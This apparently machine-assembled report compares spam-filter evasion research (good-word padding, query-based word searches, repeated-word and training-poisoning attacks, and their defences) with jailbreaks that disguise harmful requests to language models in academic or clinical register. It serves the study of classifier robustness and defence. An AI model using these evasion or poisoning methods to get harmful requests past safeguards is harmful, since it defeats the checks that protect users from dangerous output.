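# Register Shifting Against Learned Harm Classifiers: Lessons from Spam Filtering for Jailbreaks in Academic and Clinical Language

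## What is a register, and what does a harm classifier look at?

A harm classifier is any trained system that decides whether a text is harmful. Email spam filters are the most familiar older example. Newer classifiers protect language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, by deciding which requests get an answer. Engineers train both kinds on examples that people have labelled, so the verdict on a new text depends partly on how closely its wording resembles that of the examples. Spammers began exploiting this in the early 2000s by writing the way legitimate senders write. Some users now do the same to language models by phrasing a request as scholarship or clinical work, hoping for an answer that the model's makers trained it to withhold. Attempts to get such answers are called jailbreaks.

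In linguistics, a register is the variety of language used in a particular setting or profession. A register shift rewrites a request in another register without changing what it asks for. How well we should expect this to fool a classifier depends on what a register consists of and what the classifier computes.

### Registers

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe a register by its situation of use, the linguistic features that are common in it, and the function that connects the features to the situation. The features follow from the situation. For example, friends walking to a restaurant often say "I" and "you" and ask questions because they are talking to each other. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular, so news reports contain few of these pronouns or questions.

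Very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Conversation and news both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, so describing a register means counting how often each feature occurs. Douglas Biber did this in 1988 with 67 features of vocabulary and grammar. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reprints the weights he found. On the main dimension, which runs from involved to informational language, contractions have a weight of 0.90, nouns −0.80 and prepositions −0.54, so texts with many contractions tend to have fewer nouns and prepositions.

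A second tradition, which goes back to the linguist Michael Halliday, starts from the situation. Argamon (2019) explains in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* that this tradition describes a situation by its field (the subject and type of activity), its tenor (the relationship between speaker and audience) and its mode (the channel and how the text is organised). Both traditions treat register as functional, and they are compatible for the purposes of this report.

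One harmless question shows the differences. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, print it in four registers:

| Register | The question |
|---|---|
| Textbook | What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure? |
| Patient | My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it? |
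| Clinical note | Most common etiology R-sided HF? |
| Colloquial | ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol |

The vocabulary varies between "etiology" and "causes". The grammar also varies. The textbook version packs its content into one long noun phrase, the clinical note has no verb, and the colloquial version has a verb but no punctuation. Stance, the writer's attitude towards the subject and the reader, changes as well. The patient version mentions a father, while the textbook question and the note mention no people.

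Academic prose can pack a clause into a string of nouns. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, gives the example of "how quickly cracks grow in glass", which becomes "glass crack growth rate" in a research paper. The shorter phrase works as a term and fits into an equation, but it doesn't show a newcomer how its four nouns relate. Turning verbs into nouns also removes the doer from the sentence, which suits scientific writing, as *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) notes. Academic writers hedge, too. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in automated peer review, a task "is difficult" in one rewrite of a sentence and "appears challenging" in another.

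Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts of notes from 200 medical visits with the versions clinicians filed. Clinicians changed "pain" to "myalgia" and "right arm" to "R arm", and they hedged by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Most of their edits concerned facts such as doses and test orders, so wording is only part of what makes a note look clinical. Clinical writing also has more than one register. *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework* contrasts radiology reports, which use formal full sentences, with physicians' notes, which use fragments. *Linguistic and ontological challenges of multiple domains contributing to transformed health ecosystems* gives the example "MCP, pale, cld, 90/45, 130/min", which is enough for a colleague in an emergency to recognise life-threatening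 shock but takes more than fifty words to spell out in full.

Changing a request's register mostly leaves the request itself the same. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language, people compared 60 short prompts with versions rewritten in another register, and a majority judged that 57 of them still set the same task. Jailbreak researchers use the term intent preservation for the condition that a rewritten request still asks for the same harmful thing. It can fail unnoticed. For example, the AI model that Mishra and colleagues used for rewriting tended to correct medically wrong answers until they took steps to prevent it.

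### What a classifier computes

The spam filter is the easiest classifier to understand. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained theirs on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. Their program recorded which words and header details each message contained and kept those that appeared at least ten times, which left just under 290,000 features.

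A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, then asks how much more often each feature occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It assumes (this is the "naive" part) that within each class the features occur independently of one another, so their probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a message X with features x₁ to xₙ:

log( P(spam | X) / P(legit | X) ) = log( P(spam) / P(legit) ) + Σᵢ log( P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit) )

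The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each feature then adds a weight, which is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message when the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero. A word found in 1 in 100 spam messages and 1 in 1,000 legitimate ones adds log 10, or about 2.3. A word found in 1 in 1,000 spam messages and 1 in 50 legitimate ones adds log 0.05, or about −3.0. A message with both words and no other informative ones scores about −0.7, which means odds of two to one that it is legitimate. The second word outweighs the first, even though adding it doesn't change what the message is selling.

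Lowd and Meek also tested a maximum entropy filter. It has the same form, a weighted sum and a threshold, but training sets its weights to separate the two classes directly. When both filters blocked the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam.

Blocking a legitimate text is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. If a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, a spam filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed k to one. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued that losing a real message is usually far worse than seeing an unwanted one, and found that designers had mostly set the balance by rule of thumb. One early filter blocked a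 message only at a spam probability of 0.999, which implies that losing one legitimate message is as bad as letting through 999 spam messages. Another counted every word of legitimate mail twice to reduce false positives.

With language models, errors have different consequences. A false negative may give someone dangerous instructions. A false positive causes over-refusal, where the model refuses a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, because it resembles a harmful one.

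### Guard models and trained refusal

Language models mostly rely on two kinds of harm classifier. The first is a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless before they reach the main model or the user. The second is trained refusal, in which developers train the main model on human judgements of good and bad responses until it declines certain requests itself. Sharoff similarly distinguishes training a model to produce output that human annotators prefer from adding guardrails that explicitly restrict it.

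Both rely on neural language models, which, unlike a word-weight filter, process words in order and in context. A naive Bayes filter that counts single words gives an email the same score if its words are shuffled. A neural language model can distinguish a question about treating an overdose from one about causing it, even if the two share nearly all their vocabulary. A guard model still typically produces a score that its operator compares with a threshold. Trained refusal has no external threshold to adjust, so developers shift its balance of errors by further training.

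All three learn from labelled examples, without anyone specifying which properties of a text should count. Training favours whatever separates the examples by label. If harmful requests in the training data are mostly blunt and casual while harmless ones are mostly measured and technical, tone separates them quite well. A surface cue is a word or phrase that changes the verdict without changing what the text asks for or contains. How heavily today's safety classifiers rely on such cues is an empirical question discussed later.

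The experiment behind the heart-failure question gives a sense of how large such an effect can be. Mishra and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four small open language models to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. This classifier is also a weighted sum, but of the model's internal numbers instead of words. They trained it only on textbook wording and tested it on unseen facts in all four registers. They measured the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.775 on textbook wording, 0.728 on patient wording, 0.696 on colloquial wording and 0.631 on clinical notes, so the classifier lost about half of its margin over guessing on the notes. Training on a mix of all four registers raised the average across the three non-textbook registers by 0.061.

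Mishra and colleagues call the classifier largely robust to register, and by comparison it was, since moving it to a different set of medical exam questions reduced its performance about twice as much as the average change of register. But a deployed classifier also needs a threshold, and for one of the models, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. This classifier judges medical correctness and not harm, so its numbers do not transfer to guard models, but the best threshold for a guard model could also shift with register.

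### Four ways to change a text

Discussions of jailbreaks tend to conflate several ways of changing a request. Applying each to the heart-failure question helps show how they differ.

The sender can leave the question unchanged and paste a paragraph from a hospital newsletter below it. In a word-weight filter, this adds negative terms to the sum without removing any. Lowd and Meek call this a good-word attack when spammers do it with words typical of legitimate mail.

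The sender can also replace the words most likely to trigger the filter. This removes terms that add to the filter's score and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Spammers broke up drug names with stray punctuation, so people could still read the names but simple filters didn't recognise them.

A register shift changes the whole text, including features that no word list contains, such as the share of nouns or whether anyone says "I". *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) notes, in discussing Biber's dimensions, that grammatical patterns mark register "quite independently of lexical content". So swapping a word need not change the register, and a writer can change register while keeping the noun that reveals the topic, such as "heart failure", which appears in three of the four versions above.

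Finally, the sender can claim a profession or a purpose, such as "I am a cardiac nurse" or "this is for a lecture." Such a claim can be made in any register, including slang, and someone could in principle check whether it is true. A sender who just asks a question in flawless clinical shorthand makes no claim about who they are and leaves the reader to infer it.

Real attempts often combine these. If a study changes the register and adds a claimed profession in the same step, its results cannot show which change had the effect.

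### Good evidence that anyone can copy

A classifier should not ignore register altogether, because register carries real information about the writer. Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums*, found that a classifier could tell people who said they were mental health professionals from ordinary members by the language of their replies. Professionals are trained to write this way. Biber and Conrad count learning the register of a profession among the main goals of a university education, and Sharoff describes the tutors, reviewers and editors who hold newcomers to the standard. Learning to write like a clinician used to take years among clinicians, so most people who write that way are presumably clinicians.

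The spam filter arithmetic shows both the value and the weakness of this evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one user in twenty is a clinician, that clinicians use clinical shorthand in half their questions, and that everyone else uses it in one question in a hundred. Shorthand then multiplies the odds that the writer is a clinician by fifty, so a question in shorthand comes from a clinician about seven times in ten. But nearly all users who want something harmful and have heard that shorthand helps will use it, so among them it is no longer evidence that the writer is a clinician. A classifier trained on last year's users still gives shorthand the same weight as before.

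In Biber and Conrad's account, the situation people are in shapes the linguistic features they use. Someone who shifts register on purpose can use the features of clinical writing, for example, without being in a clinical situation. A classifier that receives only the text has to infer the situation from those features.

Imitating a register has also become easier. Argamon's survey already treated "translating" a text from one register into another as a research problem with working statistical methods. *Expertise Style Transfer* (2020) defined a medical version of this task to help doctors and patients understand each other, using pairs of expert and lay sentences ("dyspnea" versus "shortness of breath"). By 2026, Mishra and colleagues could use a commercial AI model to write 4,000 variants for one experiment.

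Nieth and colleagues had seven open models write in five registers, and none matched the human mix of features in any of them. The models overused nouns made from verbs, for example, and a simple classifier using Biber's features distinguished their research-paper introductions from human ones 95% of the time. But a filter that used traces of machine writing to catch impostors would also stop many real clinicians, since the clinicians Guo and colleagues studied were themselves starting from AI drafts.

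## How did good-word attacks get spam past statistical filters?

A spammer facing a filter that adds up word weights can use fewer bad words or add more good ones. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reviewed both approaches a year after an essay by Graham made such filters popular. Disguising the bad words mostly backfired. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, but the same word spelled with a 1 had 0.9998, since hardly anyone but spammers spelled it that way. In a good-word attack, the spammer leaves the bad words unchanged and adds good ones to outweigh them.

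Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 1.0. An advertisement contains two spam words, one weighing 1.0 and the other 1.5, so it scores 2.5 and is blocked. The spammer then adds two words that are common in legitimate mail and weigh −1.0 each. The score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through with both spam words still in it. Adding only one good word would have left the score at 1.5, still too high. The number of good words a spammer needs depends on how far the message starts above the threshold and how negative the available words' weights are.

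Spammers could add good words that the filter would process but the recipient would not see. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) collected tricks from real spam while developing POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter. Some messages contained rare words in white type on a white background. One hid a news report about weapons inspections in Iraq inside an invalid formatting tag, which mail programs ignore but a carelessly written filter processes. A mortgage advertisement included a passage of old-fashioned prose about letting vacant farms, in a plain-text part that readers of the formatted version never saw. These senders were already borrowing other registers, though only by pasting in text. The trick could work because naive filters count a good word wherever it appears, as Graham-Cumming (2004) noted in a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*. *Novelty, Trends and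 Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) analysed 28 million spam messages sent between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used some trick, and hidden good words were among the most common.

### Guessing the good words

The padding Graham saw rarely got spam past his filter. Most random dictionary words had never appeared in his mail, so the filter treated them as roughly neutral. Pasted articles didn't look like spam, but they didn't look much like his own correspondence either.

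Graham-Cumming tested the idea on POPFile and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. He distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses without feedback, from active attacks, in which the spammer learns which messages arrived. He reported the results of both in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). In the passive test, he added random words to a short spam message, and 0.04% of the variants got through. In the active test, he sent one user 10,000 messages, each containing random words and a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. He used these notifications to train a second filter, which identified a small set of words that could get a spam message past the original filter.

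Those words worked on one person's filter. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled readers of the experiment. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference, so both names had appeared in his legitimate mail. Someone else's good words would be different. Graham-Cumming found an easier way to look for them, which was to collect uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. About 40% of these had appeared only in his legitimate mail, although the method worked less well than the web bugs. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, calculated what probing everyone would take. Spammers had mailing lists of millions of people, so thousands of test messages to each person would mean sending and tracking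 trillions of emails.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), looked for words that would get spam past many people's filters. They added between 10 and 400 random words to a short advertisement for a spyware remover, making 1,000 variants at each length. One set used words from a dictionary, and the other used words from a list of common English words, minus any that seemed spammy. They tested the variants on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on public email collections.

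CRM114 let nothing through. The common words even raised its spam scores, perhaps because it analyzes sequences of words and some of the random sequences resembled spam. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, did much worse. With 100 common words, it marked 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate. With 100 dictionary words, it marked none as legitimate and 978 as unsure, but with 400 dictionary words, it marked 858 as legitimate. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, since 735 of the variants with 100 common words still passed.

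All of these variants came from a single message, and the developers of SpamBayes doubted that the result would hold for real users. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the test message had almost no header information, which filters normally use, and that the legitimate mail and the spam came from different sources. According to conference notes published by Apache (2004), one of the two researchers explained that the headers were removed because, with separate sources, they would have made it obvious which messages were spam. Pitt (2004), in the same discussion, suspected that public collections of legitimate mail contained many more common words than one person's inbox would.

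Meyer then reran the test with the same advertisement, training SpamBayes once on public mail and once on his own mail. The table shows how many of 1,000 variants SpamBayes passed as legitimate after common words were added.

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, public mail | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, own mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

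The message lacked those headers in every run, so the difference in the last column came from the training mail. Common words alone did not make the spam look like mail Meyer would want to read, and no variant passed as legitimate when he tried two other ways of training on his own mail. The attack still had some effect on the personal filter, which was unsure about 827 of the variants with 400 words.

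### What a guess costs

In 2005, Lowd and Meek experimented on filters shared by all users rather than personal ones. Their half a million training messages came from the Hotmail feedback loop. According to *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, by Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, Hotmail asked more than 100,000 users a day to each classify one message picked at random from their own mail. Random sampling avoided a bias in ordinary spam reports, which people tend to file about the messages that offend them most. No single user supplied enough labels for a personal filter, so Lowd and Meek trained one naive Bayes filter and one maximum entropy filter on everyone's mail together, then tested both on 10,000 later messages to other users.

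To compare the two filters, they set each threshold so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Part of this high rate reflects users' labelling mistakes and disagreements about what spam is. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to attack, which makes sense because the threshold is then higher and a spam message's score doesn't have to drop as far to get through.

They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 therefore moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of all blocked spam through. Because they knew every weight, they could use the typical weight of the words on an attack's list to calculate how many words the attack would need.

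The dictionary attack, one of three ways tested for guessing good words, picks words at random from a dictionary. It backfired because the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters, which made a message look more like spam. Adding 132 random words would have pushed a message one unit further above the naive Bayes threshold. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to have appeared in spam than in a real message. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) adds that people use a fairly restricted vocabulary in their legitimate mail.

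The frequent word attack uses the most common words in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek took these from Reuters news articles, written British English, spoken British English and posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Common words lowered the score slowly, so a spammer would need between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the source. This was sometimes more than the list contained.

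The frequency ratio attack also uses spam, which is easy to collect. It ranks words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in spam, and uses the words at the top. This is similar to how naive Bayes calculates its weights, except that the attack uses public text because the spammer can't see private mail. It worked far better. The best list needed 112 words to get spam past the naive Bayes filter and 149 to get it past the maximum entropy filter.

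These two figures somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because each comes from the best of four word lists. The list based on Reuters news needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. The Usenet list needed 149 against maximum entropy and 257 against naive Bayes. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use. Still, even the worst list against naive Bayes needed only 257 words, and a few hundred words cost almost nothing to send.

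### Searching with feedback

An active attacker can do better by testing words on the filter, for example through an account the filter protects. The attacker sees only whether each message was blocked, which usually gives little information about any one word. A message that scores far above the threshold stays blocked whether or not the last word added was good, so sending blatant spam with a few random words wastes most of the tests.

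Lowd and Meek solved this by working close to the threshold. Their program changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter's verdict changes. This produces two messages that differ by a single word, one just below the threshold and one just above it. Adding even a weak good word to the message just above the threshold is enough to get it past the filter. The program tries dictionary words in that message one by one and keeps those that get it through, until the list is long enough.

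This "first" search finds good words but doesn't rank them. A second version, the "best" search, also collects spam words by running the same test on the message just below the threshold. The program then adds a spam word to the message and checks whether a good word can still get it through. If it can, the good word must have more weight than the spam word. Repeating this with different spam words narrows the list to the strongest good words, but it takes many more tests.

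The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| "First" search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| "Best" search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lowd and Meek also tried the lists on actual messages. They added words at random from a list of 1,000 until the message got through or they had added 100 words. With words from the "first" search, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.8% less. With words from the "best" search, they blocked 87% and 99.9% less, respectively. Nobody had retrained the filters since the attack began.

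Whether it makes sense to send 60,000 test messages depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. In Lowd and Meek's example, a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past one filter can easily justify 100,000 tests, but even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming's experiment was an extreme case because it used 10,000 messages against one mailbox. Wittel and Wu had also noted that an organisation is easier to attack when all its members share one filter. A shared filter can learn from far more mail than a personal one, but once a list of good words gets spam past it, the same list will work on every mailbox it protects.

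### Why the more accurate filter was easier to evade

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, and it was harder to beat by guessing words from three of the four frequency-ratio lists. But when attackers could search for effective words by querying the filter, they needed only about a third as many added words to beat it as to beat naive Bayes. Even the "first" search, which used fewer queries, beat the maximum entropy filter with fewer added words than the "best" search needed against naive Bayes.

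On a scale where a total weight of −1 gets the median blocked spam past the filter, the average good word weighed almost the same in both filters, −0.023 in maximum entropy and −0.024 in naive Bayes. But the strongest good word weighed −0.63 in maximum entropy and only −0.13 in naive Bayes. Two words that strong would be enough to beat the maximum entropy filter, while naive Bayes would take eight. An attacker who can't tell strong words from weak ones gets roughly the average weight per word. An attacker who searches can find the strongest words, whose weights differ most between the two filters.

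Maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together, so it can give large weights to a few words that separate the classes well. This works as long as only legitimate senders use those words.

Lowd and Meek reduced the problem by penalising large weights more strongly during training. Attacks on the resulting filter needed 60% to 100% more words and more test messages, up to three times as many, but it was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected an even stronger penalty to help further but make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. A developer who compared the two filters only on mail from before the attack would have picked the one that a determined spammer could beat with nine words.

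### One word, a thousand times

Guillion and Graham-Cumming showed with POPFile in 2006 that a spammer doesn't always need a list of strong words. The filters SpamBayes and DSPAM counted a word once per message, however often it appeared. POPFile counted every repetition, on the reasonable theory that a word used ten times matters more than a word used once. It also used every word in the message, while most filters of this type used only the most informative ones.

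Repeating a word that barely distinguished legitimate mail from spam could change a filter's classification. Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a real pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had correctly given a spam probability of 0.9998. From a list of common English words, they randomly picked "one", which POPFile rated as 54% likely to indicate legitimate mail. After they pasted it in 1,000 times, POPFile rated the message as almost certainly legitimate.

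The logarithms from the previous section make this easy to check. Each "one" lowers the log-odds of spam by log(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14. The advertisement started with log-odds of about 8.7, so around 61 of the 1,000 repetitions would have been enough to bring it down to even odds.

In the mail of several long-time POPFile users, between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common words that POPFile didn't already ignore counted as evidence that a message was legitimate. Guillion and Graham-Cumming concluded that a spammer who picked one of these words at random would get through between 50% and 80% of the time, whereas users normally reported that less than 1% of spam did. They estimated this from the word weights rather than by counting delivered messages. The attack would have been simple to stop, for instance by capping the number of times a word counts. But it avoided the main difficulty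 of attacking personal filters, which was having to know something about the recipient. It also depended on a counting rule that a user comparing filters by their accuracy would never have noticed.

The repeated words could do further damage if the user corrected the mistake, because marking the message as spam added 1,000 to the spam count of an ordinary word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming chose three common words that all appeared in one legitimate email and added each of them 1,000 times to three spam messages. After they marked these messages as spam, POPFile classified the legitimate email as spam too.

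Stern and colleagues had studied this kind of harm two years earlier by adding 100 common words to every spam message in a test collection, including those used for training. The share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 85% to 67%, because the filter treated everyday words as signs of spam. But it also caught slightly more spam. An individual spammer therefore does better by leaving the common words out, so the researchers thought the attack would need the cooperation of all the biggest spammers.

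Graham-Cumming tried the reverse in 2006, flooding a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute the evidence against real spam words. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 advertisements delivered.

### Padding and rewriting

Almost all of these attacks add words to an advertisement and leave the advertisement unchanged. A string of unrelated words is easy to recognise, but Lowd and Meek noted that a spammer could disguise it by searching the web for paragraphs with many good words, or by having a language model write sentences around them. Wittel and Wu suggested transforming the message itself using a vocabulary of good words, which would have been close to a register shift.

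Graham had already concluded in 2003 that rewriting spam in less spammy language was the only spammer strategy likely to succeed, but he didn't expect to see much of it. A mortgage offer is hard to write without the word "mortgage", which had a spam probability of 0.9995 in his filter, and any euphemism would have to be one that earlier mortgage spammers hadn't used. The work would also fall on individual spammers, whom Graham considered much less clever than the people who wrote their software. The software could insert random words or break up suspicious ones, but Graham wrote that "it would take AI" to rewrite a message in another style.

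He also thought that rewritten spam would sell less, because the people who respond to spam need capital letters and exclamation marks to get them to act. Peters described a rare trick with a similar problem. The spammer replies to something the recipient has posted on a public mailing list and quotes the original post in full. The recipient's own words get the message past the filter, and nearly everyone opens a reply to their own post. But Peters expected that most people would be too annoyed at finding an advertisement there to buy anything.

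## What did email providers do about good-word attacks, and what worked?

A good word helps a spammer only while it stays rare in spam. In the invented example from the first section, a word found in 1 in 1,000 spam messages and 1 in 50 legitimate ones added −3.0 to a message's score. If spammers start putting that word in 1 in 20 of their messages, its weight after the next retraining becomes log(0.05/0.02), or about +0.9, so the same padding raises a message's spam score.

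One defence is to retrain the filter often. Email providers could also change how the filter combines the evidence in a message, or use evidence that padding doesn't affect, such as the address a message comes from. Researchers later found a way to pressure the sellers behind the spam, through their banks.

### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek tested retraining against their own attacks. They split their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they padded the spam with words from their attack lists, then added all 5,000 messages to the 500,000 original training messages and retrained the filters. Because so few new messages would hardly have changed the weights, they tried including up to 100 copies of each. They then padded the spam in the other half from the same lists and ran it through the retrained filters. The table compares the amount of padded spam the retrained filters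 blocked with the amount of spam the original filters blocked before any attack.

| Filter | Source of good words | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | "First" search | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | "Best" search | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | "First" search | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy | "Best" search | −99.9% | −0.15% |

The retrained filters also blocked slightly more unpadded spam than before. The maximum entropy filter had been much easier to attack, but it recovered as well as naive Bayes did. Lowd and Meek took this to mean that it depends more on frequent retraining than naive Bayes does.

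The test favored the defender, though. The padding in both halves came from the same lists of 1,000 words, so the filters had already been trained on the words the attacker would use. Lowd and Meek also picked the number of copies that worked best on their test data. Most importantly, the attacker never got to respond to the retrained filter. A real spammer could search it for new good words, and the quicker search had needed only a few thousand test messages. The outcome then depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter, and called their experiments preliminary.

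A provider can try to slow the spammer's search for good words. Graham-Cumming pointed out that an active attack fails if the spammer gets no feedback, for instance because the recipient's mail program doesn't load remote images and the server sends no error messages. That may be enough for a private mailbox, but at a public provider such as Hotmail, spammers can open their own accounts and see what arrives. Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter misclassify some messages on purpose. But a spammer can send each test message several times and average the results, and the extra mistakes affect everyone else.

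### Judging a message in parts

The filters described so far add up all the evidence in a message, so enough good words can cancel out any number of bad ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, instead split each message into parts and treat the message as spam if at least one part is spam. This approach, called multiple-instance learning, comes from drug research, where a molecule that can take several shapes counts as active if any one of them binds to the target.

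The filter estimates how likely each part is to be legitimate and multiplies the results:

P(message is legitimate) = Πⱼ P(part j is legitimate)

Suppose the part with the advertisement has a 5% chance of being legitimate and the part with the padding has a 99% chance. The whole message then has a chance of 0.05 × 0.99, or just under 5%. More padding can't raise this figure, because no part's probability can exceed 1. But this only works if the filter separates the padding from the advertisement.

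Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways to do that. The simplest cuts the message in half, since spammers usually put their padding at the beginning or the end. Another sorts the words by whether they were typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral in the training data. The other two compare the message as a whole with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

The researchers sorted 36,674 emails by date into 11 batches, then trained each of these filters on one batch and tested it on the next. They padded half of the spam in the test batches with up to 500 words from a list of 1,000 good words. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, and measured recall, the share of all spam it caught.

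| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Split by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split into halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| No split, logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| No split, naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Logistic regression is another name for Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter. Only half of the spam contained padding, so a filter with a recall of 0.5 could have missed practically all of the padded spam. If the filters still caught unpadded spam at the old rate, logistic regression stopped only about 15% of the padded messages, while the filter that sorted words by type stopped about 89%. The word-sorting filter was trained without any padded messages, so unlike retraining, this defence doesn't require the provider to know the attacker's words in advance.

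Without any attack, the filter that sorted words by type missed 3.7% of spam, compared with 1.4% for logistic regression. The researchers also tried ignoring good words altogether, which made a filter immune to padding, but its recall never got above 0.757. Good words help a filter recognise legitimate mail, and it gets much worse at this when it ignores them.

The other ways of splitting were weaker. When the researchers scattered the good words through the message instead of putting them at the end, recall for the filter that cut messages in half fell further, to 0.506. The two methods based on average messages ended with recall of 0.607 and 0.565, little better than not splitting at all. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew which words each filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message. The best filter's recall fell to 0.743, and the filters that didn't split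 messages caught less than 6% of spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, though they thought no real spammer would know that much.

They also tested a filter that compares how well a message compresses alongside spam and alongside legitimate mail. By default, it read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message, and the padding came at the end, so at first it seemed to withstand padding fairly well. When it read 10,000 bytes, its recall with 500 added words dropped to 0.627.

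Jorgensen and colleagues also tried retraining, and found that padding half of the training spam with 10 words from the list made almost all of the filters much more resistant. With 30 or more, padding spam made it easier to catch. They warned that this works only if spammers keep using words that the filter has already seen in spam. They also describe a 2005 experiment by Webb and others that tested four filters on around a million messages. The filters were up to 98% accurate on normal mail but only 50% to 75% accurate on spam mixed with passages from legitimate messages. Training on such mixtures also helped.

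All of these defences were designed to catch padding. The filter that sorts words by type catches a padded mortgage offer because "mortgage" is still in it. If a spammer rewrote the offer without any words typical of spam, no part of the message would look like spam, so splitting it up wouldn't help.

### Poisoned training mail

Retraining requires fresh mail, and spammers write much of it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how spammers could take advantage of this. Stern and colleagues had already found that training a filter on spam that contains common words makes it block more legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues designed messages to maximize this effect.

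Researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. Each attack message contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a large collection of Usenet posts. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make most users turn it off. Attack messages built from a standard English dictionary did less damage because they lacked the slang and misspellings found in real emails.

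The 1% figure understates the attack's size. Nelson and colleagues note that when the attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages together. At 1%, the ratio would have been about three to one. A provider that excluded enormous messages from training would have stopped this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks but didn't test this.

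They also tried to block one particular email. For example, a company could try to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam containing the rival's name and products. In a small test with 20 target emails, 300 attack messages changed the verdict on 60% of the targets when 30% of the words in the target email were guessed correctly.

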